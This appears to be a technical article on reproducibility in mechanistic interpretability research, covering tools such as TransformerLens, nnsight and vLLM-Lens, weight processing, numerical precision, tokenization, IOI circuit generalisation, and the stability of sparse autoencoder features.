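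NDIF is now open and free to use. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and is available for research and education to people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can use nnsight on their own hardware or run their own service from NDIF's public code. Users can run some experiments without programming in a web application called Workbench. NDIF's current example uses Llama-3.1-8B, and it tested Llama 3.1 405B in an earlier pilot. The service hosts only a selection of models, listed on a status page, so a paper that used it is easy to check only while its model stays on the list.

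vLLM-Lens, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2026, takes another approach. vLLM is a widely used program for running language models quickly, and vLLM-Lens adds hooks to it. The program gains speed by processing tokens from several users' prompts in the same forward pass, so the plugin has to work out which rows belong to which prompt before it reads or changes anything. In the developers' benchmark, models generated 1,000 answers while the tool saved the residual stream at one layer. vLLM-Lens was 8 times as fast as plain Hugging Face code and 45 times as fast as TransformerLens. They ran the test on the cluster they had tuned it for, which may flatter the result, and a version of nnsight then in development closed most of the gap on a single GPU.

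The developers also ran three lie detectors on the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5, covering 371 conversations in under five minutes. But vLLM-Lens currently works only on the residual stream. Researchers can use it to test whether a direction in the stream predicts or changes behaviour. To test a claim about particular attention heads, they still need one of the more flexible libraries or an extension to vLLM-Lens.

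### Who maintains the libraries, and what happens to old notebooks

Neel Nanda handed over TransformerLens some years ago. Bryce Meyer then maintained it and designed most of TransformerBridge. When Meyer had to step back, Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with him elsewhere, became the primary maintainer in February 2026.

For a time, the work depended on small donations. In 2025, Meyer asked for $10,000 to spend two months on TransformerBridge, through Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects. Nanda paid for those two months. A supporter pointed out on the same page that more than 500 public code repositories relied on the library, including some from Meta and the AI evaluation group METR. Meyer later found funding to work full-time until the end of the year.

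nnsight has steadier support, from a US National Science Foundation grant. nnterp began as one person's project, though a 2026 conference poster, *NDIF*, presents it as one of NDIF's three core tools.

Old TransformerLens notebooks still mostly run because HookedTransformer remains available throughout version 3 and the old hook names work as aliases for the new ones. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now an alias for `blocks.0.hook_in`. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove HookedTransformer, and Larson says the aliases might go too. Once HookedTransformer is removed, a notebook from 2023 will fail at the line that loads the model unless someone installs an old version of the library or updates the code.

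Updating is usually quick. In the example in the TransformerLens migration guide, the researcher changes the import and the loading call, and adds a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The last step is the easiest to forget because the notebook runs without it, but skipping it changes the activations, since the bridge no longer processes the weights by default. Some older notebooks need more work, because the new loading call has no option for spreading a model over several GPUs or for loading only its first few layers.

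Installing an old version of TransformerLens is safer for a reproduction, but the researcher also has to fix the version of transformers. The Llama and Qwen experiments that broke in 2025 could fail even if the researchers had not changed their own code, because a fresh installation fetched a newer release. If the only detail given in a paper is that it used "TransformerLens", readers cannot tell whether the model ran on the library's own code or on Hugging Face's.

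## Weight processing and numerical precision

If two researchers run the same prompt through GPT-2 small, one in TransformerLens 2 and the other in nnsight, they get the same next-token probabilities but different residual streams. This is because TransformerLens 2 processes the model's weights to make some analyses simpler. Rounding adds smaller differences, which depend on the number format, the software and how many prompts the researcher runs at once.

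### The four default steps

Most of the rewriting relies on LayerNorm, the operation through which every part of GPT-2 reads the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the stream vector *x*, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale *w* and bias *b*:

$$n(x) = \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\mathrm{sd}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{LN}(x) = w \odot n(x) + b$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. *further comments*, a page of notes on the library, derives the four steps the old loader applied by default.

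The loader folds the scale and bias into the next layer. That layer is linear, with some weights *W* and bias *c*, so

$$W(w \odot n + b) + c = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(w))\,n + (c + Wb)$$

The loader stores the two bracketed terms on the right as the new weights and bias. LayerNorm then only centres and scales its input, and the next layer's output is unchanged.

It also centres the weights that write to the stream, subtracting the mean from every vector that the embeddings, attention heads and MLPs can add. LayerNorm would have subtracted that mean anyway, so this doesn't affect any later component. The notes express doubt about whether removing this dimension is useful: "I have no idea! I'm not convinced it is".

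The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. Centring it subtracts the average logit, *k*, from every logit. The probabilities stay the same because the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_t - k}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s - k}} = \frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s}}$$

The last step concerns value biases. An attention head computes a value vector *v* at each position, averages these vectors using its attention weights *A*, and multiplies the result by an output matrix *W*<sub>O</sub>. Each value includes the same bias *b*<sub>V</sub>, and the attention weights sum to 1, so

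$$W_O \sum_j A_j (v_j + b_V) = W_O \sum_j A_j v_j + W_O b_V$$

The last term is the same whatever the head attends to. The loader moves it into the bias of the whole attention layer.

### A worked example

An example model has a four-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Mary" and "John". Head A writes (4, 3, 0, 1) and head B writes (1, 2, 1, 0), so the stream is (5, 5, 1, 1). Its mean is 3 and its standard deviation is 2, so the normalized stream is *n* = (1, 1, −1, −1). With scale *w* = (1, 2, 3, 1) and bias *b* = (0, 0, 0, 1), LayerNorm outputs (1, 2, −3, 0). The unembedding vectors are (4, 1, 1, 1) for "Mary" and (0, −1, −1, 1) for "John", so the logits are 3 and 1.

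Folding changes the unembedding vectors to (4, 2, 3, 1) and (0, −2, −3, 1), each with a bias of 1. Centring then subtracts their average and leaves (2, 2, 3, 0) and (−2, −2, −3, 0), with no bias. The heads now write (2, 1, −2, −1) and (0, 1, 0, −1). The stream is (2, 2, −2, −2), *n* is unchanged, and the logits are 1 and −1.

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the contributions of the components that add to the residual stream. To find a head's contribution, a researcher centres its output, divides by the residual stream's standard deviation, and multiplies by the final LayerNorm's scale weights *w* and the token's unembedding vector.

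| Quantity | Original weights | Processed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Mary" | 88% | 88% |
| Logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Logits of "Mary" and "John" | 3 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Length of the stream vector | 7.2 | 4 |
| Contributions of A and B to the "Mary" logit | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| Contributions of A and B to the logit difference | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |

With the original weights, head A seems to contribute most to the "Mary" logit, but it raises the "John" logit by just as much. Centring the unembedding removes the part of each contribution that is the same for every token.

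### What survives processing

In a LayerNorm model such as GPT-2, these quantities stay the same, apart from rounding:

- probabilities and logit differences
- attention patterns, and the queries and keys behind them
- the activations of MLP neurons
- each component's contribution to a logit difference, provided the researcher includes *w*

These change:

- individual logits, and each component's contribution to a single logit
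- the residual stream and its norm
- the outputs of heads and MLPs
- value vectors

Most interventions have the same effect with the original and processed weights, as long as the researcher saves and inserts activations in the same version. Zero ablation of a single head is an exception. With the original weights, it also removes the constant that the value bias adds to the head's output. With processed weights, that constant is in the layer's bias, so it stays. Two researchers who set head 9.6 of the same model to zero can therefore get different results. Mean ablation avoids this because, with the original weights, the mean includes the constant.

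### Models with RMSNorm

Llama, Qwen and Gemma use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean and has no bias. Folding its scale is still valid. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, users should switch off two parts of the folding code for these models: the bias folding and an extra centring of the weights that read from the residual stream.

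Centring the writing weights is also invalid with RMSNorm, because it would change the inputs to later layers. RMSNorm turns the stream (5, 5, 1, 1) into about (1.39, 1.39, 0.28, 0.28), but turns the centred stream (2, 2, −2, −2) into (1, 1, −1, −1).

The other two steps do not depend on the type of normalisation. Folding value biases works in any model that has them, but Llama has none. Centring the unembedding works if the logits go straight into the softmax. Gemma 2 first compresses the logits to keep them within a maximum value, so subtracting a constant before that step would change the probabilities. Comparing log probabilities before and after processing is a quick way to catch an invalid step.

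### The new default in TransformerLens 3

TransformerBridge processes the weights only if the researcher calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`, and an old notebook that skips this call can give wrong attributions without raising an error. Suppose its code centres each head's output, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by the model's unembedding. This was correct when the unembedding already contained *w*, but with the original weights it leaves *w* out. In the example above, the code would calculate a contribution to the logit difference of 3 from head A, which actually contributes nothing, and 1 from head B. Adding up the contributions is a good check, because they would sum to 4 when the model's logit difference is 2.

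This is why TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* still recommends processing weights for direct logit attribution and describes attributions from raw weights as wrong. They are wrong if the code assumes folded weights, but an analysis that explicitly multiplies by *w* gets the right contributions to a logit difference from either raw or processed weights.

The TransformerLens documentation does not make clear when an old notebook would fail visibly. According to the compatibility page, the old hook names exist only after the compatibility-mode call, so a notebook that uses them without it should stop with an error. The migration guide, however, describes the names as working on any bridge. Researchers who want the old names with the original weights can pass `no_processing=True` to the call.

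The call changes the weights in place, and undoing it requires reloading the model. The developers warn against calling it twice, which can easily happen when a user reruns a notebook cell. Centring an already centred matrix changes nothing in exact arithmetic, but folding *w* a second time is harmless only if the first call reset *w* to ones. Reloading the model is safer than relying on that reset. Dictionaries trained on processed activations need processed activations as input.

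### Rounding and the order of addition

This algebra assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and how much they round depends on the number format. The 32-bit format fp32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one. Of the two common 16-bit (half-precision) formats, fp16 stores 10 and bf16 stores 7, so bf16 cannot represent any number between 1 and 1.0078.

Rounding makes the order of addition matter. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.0078. If 1 is added first or second, each small number is rounded away and the result is 1.

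A GPU may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Willison (2025) quotes engineers at Thinking Machines, an AI company, who argue that changing batch sizes are the main reason a language model service gives different answers to the same prompt. The usual explanation had been that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Rerunning the same batch on the same machine usually gives exactly the same numbers, which makes results easier to reproduce.

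Three studies from 2026 measured how often such changes alter the most likely next token: *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty), *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri), and *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu).

| Study | Change | Top token differs in bf16 | In fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty | Batch of 1 or 32, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.0% of positions | None |
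| Khatri | Batches of 4, 8 or 16, three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 2.1% of prompts | None |
| Wu and Xu | Plain or fused attention code, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% of prompts | Logits agree to within 0.0001 |

Plain ("eager") attention code computes the whole attention pattern and rounds it to bf16 before using it. Fused code is faster and keeps these intermediate values in fp32. Tools such as nnterp need the eager version to expose attention patterns, so a researcher who looks at the patterns may be running a slightly different model from one who doesn't. Wu and Xu found that the largest logit change across the whole vocabulary was 2.08 on average. The difference between the logits of two particular names will usually change much less.

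Khatri also found that, in bf16, changing the batch size moved the residual stream by about 1% of its length for the two larger models. In fp16 the change was about an eighth of that, as expected from its three extra bits of precision. But fp16 has a smaller range, and Gemma-3-4B exceeded it, so its activations at the three deeper layers Khatri recorded were not valid numbers.

A quick test can easily miss these effects. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that with sequences of 512 tokens, batch size did not change the gap between the top two logits in bf16. With 384 tokens, a batch of 8 or 16 changed more than half of these gaps, but a batch of 32 changed none.

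Low precision can break the equivalence between a processed model and the original. According to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the loss of Pythia-70M rises from 4.55 in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16. Its logits share an offset with a median of 1,061, while the top two differ by a median of 0.73. Near 1,061, bf16 numbers are 8 apart, so rounding removes most of the differences between the top logits. Centring the unembedding in fp32 would remove the offset, so the processed model would probably predict much better in bf16 than the original.

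### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs, called experts. If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one runs. The TransformerLens developers compared their version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, with the default one in half precision. The library's *Special Cases* page gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute error in the logits. That is small next to most effects in circuit research, but a few tokens could still have much larger errors. The page recommends skipping weight processing or using a more precise number format.

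It is less clear how much routing adds to the effect of batching. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared completions of the same prompt in different batches. Among the mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b gave three or four distinct completions and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two. Qwen3-14B, which has no experts, also gave two. The experiment did not record which experts ran, so it cannot show that routing caused the differences. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) keeps the chosen experts fixed and examines another possible cause, the order in which the software adds up their outputs.

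A routing change disrupts a circuit more than a small logit error does. If the router selects a different expert from the one in the circuit, that part of the circuit doesn't run.

### When rounding matters to a finding

Rounding is usually a minor concern when patching on fixed prompts. The average IOI logit difference in GPT-2 small is 3.56, and the model takes up only about half a gigabyte in fp32, so there is little reason to use lower precision. Khatri also tested probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment from an activation. When the probes used the last token of the prompt, changes in batch size and precision altered only 0.076% of their classifications.

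Generated text is much less stable, because one changed token alters everything the model reads afterwards. In the cases where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts had changed by the twentieth generated token. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths problems with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Over 90% of its answers diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. An experiment on generated text is easier to check if the authors release the text, because others can then feed the same tokens back into the model.

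Cut-offs can also turn a small numerical difference into a different conclusion. If a circuit includes every head above some score, rounding can move a borderline head in or out. The choice of score matters too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran models 50 times while varying the other prompts run alongside. They found that probabilities varied mainly when they were between 0.1 and 0.9, while logits varied by similar amounts at every probability level. A score based on probabilities can therefore hide rounding noise when the model is very confident, but a logit difference will still show it.

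Numerical errors can be larger in gradients, which some methods use to estimate the effect of many patches at once. In *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026), a score built from squared gradients was usually about the same in bf16 and fp32. But for three or four of 512 sequences in one set, the bf16 score was more than ten times too large, and in one case over 1,000 times too large. A few such sequences can dominate an average. A simpler score that multiplied each gradient by a change in the weights was barely affected. Patching estimates have a similar form, so they may also be less vulnerable to these errors.

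Researchers can measure the noise in an experiment by running the same prompts twice in identical batches and once with a different batch size. If an effect is no larger than the change between batch sizes, it could be due to rounding. When two libraries disagree, TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* suggests repeating the comparison in 64-bit precision. A difference due to rounding should shrink by about eight orders of magnitude, while one caused by a bug will stay about the same size.

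## Prompts, tokenization and datasets

Two researchers who load identical weights can still give the model different inputs. Papers usually print their prompts as text, but the model receives a list of token ids, and the same text can produce different lists. The choice of prompts also limits the conclusions that a correct measurement can support, since a circuit found on one kind of sentence may not describe how the model handles another.

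### One sentence, several token lists

GPT-2's tokenizer splits "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" into 13 tokens, one for each word and one for the comma. Adding a BOS token at the start moves every word by one position. The tokenizer splits " Neel" into " Ne" and "el", so replacing both Johns with Neel moves the words after the first Neel by one position and the words after the second by two.

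| Token | Position, no BOS | Position with BOS | Position with "Neel", no BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "John" (or "Neel") | 1 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| "Mary" | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Comma | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Second "John" (or "Neel") | 9 | 10 | 10 and 11 |
| "for" | 12 | 13 | 14 |

A split name therefore puts the comma, instead of the repeated name, at position 9, which is the same error the BOS token caused in the earlier patching example. It also complicates the score because, if "Neel" is the right answer, the only logit available at "for" is the one for " Ne", which can also start other words.

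Spaces cause similar trouble. After "for", the natural next token is " Mary" with its space, which is entry 5335 in GPT-2's vocabulary. The logit for "Mary" without the space measures how likely the model is to write "forMary". If the prompt ends in a space, the tokenizer makes that space a separate final token. The model then predicts from an unusual position, because in ordinary text the space nearly always belongs to the next word. The IOI templates avoid a related problem by never starting with a name, so every name has a leading space.

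A chat model's template wraps the user's text in markers that show whose turn it is, and sometimes adds a default system message. This moves the user's words to later positions. With the template, the final token may be a marker that opens the assistant's turn instead of the last word of the question. Some templates also include a BOS token, so the prompt will have two if the tokenizer adds its own.

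### Why TransformerLens adds a BOS token

TransformerLens adds a BOS token by default, even for models trained without one. According to the source code printed in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), this is because attention heads often use the first position as a resting place. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is useful to it, its weight still has to go somewhere, often to the first token. The model then tends to lose information about the word there. A BOS token in that position prevents this from happening to a real word. The developers say this seems to give better results in practice, but they cite no experiment. Some models have a different default. For BLOOM, for example, the library adds no BOS token.

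By default, TransformerLens prepends a BOS token to the input, but only when the input is a string. If a researcher tokenizes the text with Hugging Face's tokenizer and passes the ids to the same model, TransformerLens uses them unchanged, so one notebook can contain the same prompt with and without the added token. The documentation attributes most off-by-one position errors to this setting and advises turning it off when tokenizing a fragment of a prompt. With the default, converting " Mary" to tokens returns two ids, and the first is the BOS token.

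Adding a BOS token shifts every position in an IOI prompt by one, which probably affects the researcher's code more than the model's behavior. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject. The logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. These heads seem to pass on a relative position, which a BOS token doesn't change.

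Averages over positions are more sensitive to whether the prompt starts with a BOS token, because activations at the first position are often much larger than elsewhere. Suppose the residual stream vector has length 3,000 at the first position and 100 at every other position (invented numbers). Without a BOS token, the average length over the 13 tokens of the IOI prompt is 323. With a BOS token, the large vector is at the BOS position, and the average length over the same 13 tokens is 100.

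Attention scores have the same problem on a smaller scale. In the study of previous-token heads described earlier, Trott scored each head on a sentence of *n* tokens by

$$R = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A(i, i-1)$$

where *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the attention from token *i* to the one before it. The sum leaves out the first token, which has no predecessor. But a head that always rests on the first position still gets full marks at the second token, because the first position is also the previous one. On a 13-token sentence it scores 1/12, or 8%, without tracking previous tokens at all. This hardly affects a clear previous-token head, but it could matter when comparing weak ones.

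### Padding

To run prompts of different lengths together, a library adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. TransformerLens pads on the right unless the user or the tokenizer specifies otherwise. Right padding does not affect the real tokens, since a token cannot attend to later ones, but it can cause code to read the wrong prediction. If the 13-token prompt shares a batch with a 16-token one, code that takes the last position for every prompt reads the shorter prompt's prediction after three padding tokens instead of after its last real token.

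Padding on the left puts every prompt's final token in the last position, but it also lets real tokens attend to the padding and makes GPT-2's position numbering start at the padding instead of the first real token. The code therefore has to mask the padding and correct the positions. TransformerLens does both when the tokenizer pads on the left. GPT-2 uses the same token for BOS and padding, so the library also has to determine whether the last of the leading copies is a real BOS token.

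### Checks that take a few minutes

Most of these mistakes raise no error, but in TransformerLens four lines catch many of them:

```python
print(model.to_str_tokens(prompt))
mary = model.to_single_token(" Mary")
john = model.to_single_token(" John")
pos = model.get_token_position(" John", prompt, mode="last")
```

The first line prints the tokens as text, including any BOS token. The second and third stop with an error if an answer splits into multiple tokens. They don't catch a missing space, because "Mary" is also a single token, so looking at the model's top predictions also helps. The last line finds the repeated name instead of relying on a fixed number.

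One can check for padding errors by running a prompt alone and again in a mixed-length batch, then comparing the logits at its last non-padding token. In fp32, they should match apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger gap suggests a problem with the attention mask, the position IDs or the index used to select the token.

### How the IOI dataset limits the claim

A tokenization mistake can make a result wrong because the number does not measure what the paper describes. Correcting the code fixes this. If the dataset is narrow, the number is right but holds only for sentences like those tested, so researchers have to test other prompts or make a narrower claim.

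With 100 names, about 20 places and about 20 objects, one IOI template can produce nearly four million sentences, but there are only 15 templates. Each template can put the names in two orders, which researchers call ABBA and BABA, where A is the indirect object and B is the subject. The sentence about John, Mary and the flowers is BABA. Averaging over 100,000 prompts gives a precise result for these 30 patterns but little evidence about other wordings.

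Miller and colleagues found that the circuit was consistently more faithful on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, so the overall faithfulness score depends on the mix of the two orders.

The contrast prompts, which supply the replacement activations, differ between studies:

| Contrast for "When John and Mary went to the store, John…" | What changes |
|---|---|
| "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi…" | Every name, and no name occurs twice |
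| "When John and Mary went to the store, Naomi…" | Only the repeated name, and no name occurs twice |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary…" | Only the repeated name, and the right answer becomes "John" |

Wang and colleagues computed their averages from the first kind, often called ABC prompts. They averaged within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's faithfulness rose steadily as they averaged over more ABC prompts. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template.

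The second kind of contrast comes from *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026). This contrast leaves the first clause unchanged, so it tests how the model uses the repetition rather than how it stores the two names. The TransformerLens notebook uses the third kind.

Researchers also differ on whether to keep prompts that the model gets wrong. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) keeps only IOI prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly, with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts. This removes fewer than 1% of the prompts under the usual criterion, which counts an answer as correct if the model ranks the right name above the other one. On harder prompts, filtering could remove a large share, and the result would then describe only how the model works when it succeeds.

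Natural text avoids the narrowness of templates. Trott used ten stories of about 1,000 words each and found that the heads behaved very similarly across them. Stories were suitable because previous-token attention can be measured on any text. A patching experiment needs a right answer and a matching contrast prompt, which are much harder to find in a story.

### The IOI circuit on changed prompts

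The algorithm that Wang and colleagues proposed discards any name that occurs twice, so it should fail when both names occur twice. When they added a sentence about Mary's good day, the full model's logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. With a sentence about John instead, it was 3.64, so the extra length was not the cause. They did not test the circuit on these prompts.

For *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) generated 200 prompts of each of three types: the original, one with an added "Mary was happy", and one with a further "Mary sat on a bench".

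| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain, which Nainani and colleagues traced to the ablation. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition are active only at the second "John". The ablation replaces their output at every other position, including the second "Mary", with an average. The circuit therefore has no information that Mary is repeated too, and it reliably avoids predicting John. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

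They then searched for new circuits on the changed prompts and found the same 26 heads. With 10 connections added from the second "Mary", and another 10 from the third in prompts that had one, the circuit reached just under 0.8 of the model's performance. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is fair for the list of heads, but the proposed algorithm does not explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The choice seems to depend partly on word order, since previous-token head 2.2 attends more to whichever name came first.

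A circuit can also fail without any change to the task. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searches the original datasets for the inputs on which a circuit and the full model differ most. The IOI circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation each failed to match the model on a significant fraction of ordinary prompts for their tasks. A circuit for the greater-than task, completing a range of years with a later year, had no significant failures of this kind.

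### Does each wording have its own circuit?

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. They made 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each of 15 templates in each of two orders, and kept those the model answered correctly. Their method works backwards from the answer to find which earlier components caused each head to attend where it did. They then grouped the prompts by how much their circuits overlapped.

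Franco and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two clear groups by name order, ABBA and BABA. Circuits in Pythia-160M grouped by wording, and those in Gemma-2 2B grouped by neither. The groups shared many heads. Name mover 9.9, for example, appeared in both of GPT-2's groups but received very different input in each. The groups were clearer when the researchers compared the signals passed between components than when they compared the components alone. Whether two prompts use "the same circuit" therefore depends partly on how much detail the circuit includes.

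Wu, Tonin and Cevher reached a stronger conclusion with a different method. They scored every connection in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on 1,000 prompts per task and kept the most important ones for each prompt. For subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups with almost no connections in common. In one case, patching a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt made the model favour singular verbs on another. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

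*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It also studies subject-verb agreement, but fixes one circuit and tests whether that circuit is enough to control the verb in other sentences. The circuit scored 83% on its original template and between 81% and 88% under most changes to it. The exception was an adverb just before the verb. The circuit also worked with new nouns and verbs and on naturalistic sentences.

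The two agreement studies may not conflict as much as they seem to. One compares which connections rank highest on each prompt, while the other tests whether a fixed set is sufficient. A large enough circuit could contain the important connections for several wordings and pass the second test, even if those connections barely overlap between wordings. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports an intermediate result for IOI, where circuits of about 500 connections, found from different phrasings of one prompt, all shared a core of 66.

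Low overlap between the circuits for two wordings also needs a baseline, because circuits differ even between two samples of the same wording. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for models that rate text on a scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the top 200 connections in the circuits for the original and reworded instructions overlapped by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the original data overlapped by only 65–70%, so in this case rewording changed the circuit no more than new examples did.

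## Released sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The weights of GPT-2 small are enough to identify "head 9.6", but identifying "feature 1234 at layer 8" also requires the separately trained dictionary that the feature belongs to. Since 2024, Google DeepMind, Fudan University, Alibaba's Qwen team and several individuals have released dictionaries that anyone can download.

### How an SAE works

An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder computes one number per feature from an activation *x*, and an activation rule σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results:

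$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the feature directions. A feature is active on a token when its entry in *z* is above zero. One public dictionary for GPT-2 small has about 25,000 features, of which an average of 57 are active per token at layer 7. Researchers call this average L0.

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

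The first term is the reconstruction error, and *S* is a penalty for using features. A larger λ gives a sparser dictionary that reconstructs less well. SAEs differ mainly in the activation rule and the penalty:

- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty is the sum of the activations. This also shrinks the activations of features that ought to be strongly active.
- TopK keeps the *K* largest numbers, so it needs no penalty.
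- JumpReLU keeps a number only if it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. The penalty counts the active features.

Here is what the rules do to three features on two tokens (invented numbers):

| Encoder output | ReLU | TopK with *K* = 1 | JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 0.4, −1.0 | 2.5, 0.4, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 |
| 2.5, 1.5, −1.0 | 2.5, 1.5, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0 | 2.5, 1.5, 0 |

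TopK keeps only the *K* strongest features on each token, so it can drop a feature just because others are stronger. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training with TopK and then switching to a JumpReLU threshold that lets through *K* features on average. A researcher who loads the weights with the wrong rule will therefore see different features.

To ablate feature *i*, a researcher can subtract its contribution *z<sub>i</sub>d<sub>i</sub>* from the activation, where *d<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction. Feeding the model the reconstruction without that feature instead also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. SAELens has an option that adds this missing part back as an error term.

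A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, the normalised residual stream. If attention patterns are held fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder features in different layers is linear, which makes it much easier to calculate how much one contributed to the other. Some transcoders also have a skip connection, an extra matrix that adds a linear function of the input to the output, so the features only have to account for the rest. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones.

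### Retraining gives different features

A second researcher could try to train a new dictionary from the published recipe. For Gemma Scope, this would take a great deal of computing power and storage, since Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computing power that went into training GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Training a dictionary for GPT-2 small takes about three hours, but the new dictionary would have partly different features.

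*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compared two random seeds for several layers of GPT-2 and found that training was robust to the choice of seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) later tested larger TopK dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between their encoder vectors and between their decoder vectors.

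For an MLP in Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 features trained with different seeds shared 42% of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. For Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30%. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features lowered it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the experiment at a larger scale with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. An average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and the dictionary size differ, and only the decoder vectors had to match. Most features came back either in nearly every run or in almost none. The proportions depend on the activation rule:

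| Activation rule | Average active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of other runs | Features in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |

ReLU dictionaries are the most reproducible but reconstruct less well. More training does not eliminate instability, since about 8% of features in the TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

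Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than switching off stable ones, even though they switched off four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details of the text. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

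The unstable features of one run also span roughly the same subspace as those of another. If the model uses a two-dimensional plane to represent several related things, different runs can learn different directions in it. When Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with this structure, features in the shared plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs, while the others nearly always reappeared. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. When one does, a researcher with another dictionary could still test a claim about the plane, but not a claim about the single feature.

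A feature with a convincing explanation may not be reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where the feature was active, but the closest match in an SAE trained with a different seed was an unrelated feature. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanations of these SAEs' features could still score highly, but few of the features reappeared under another seed.

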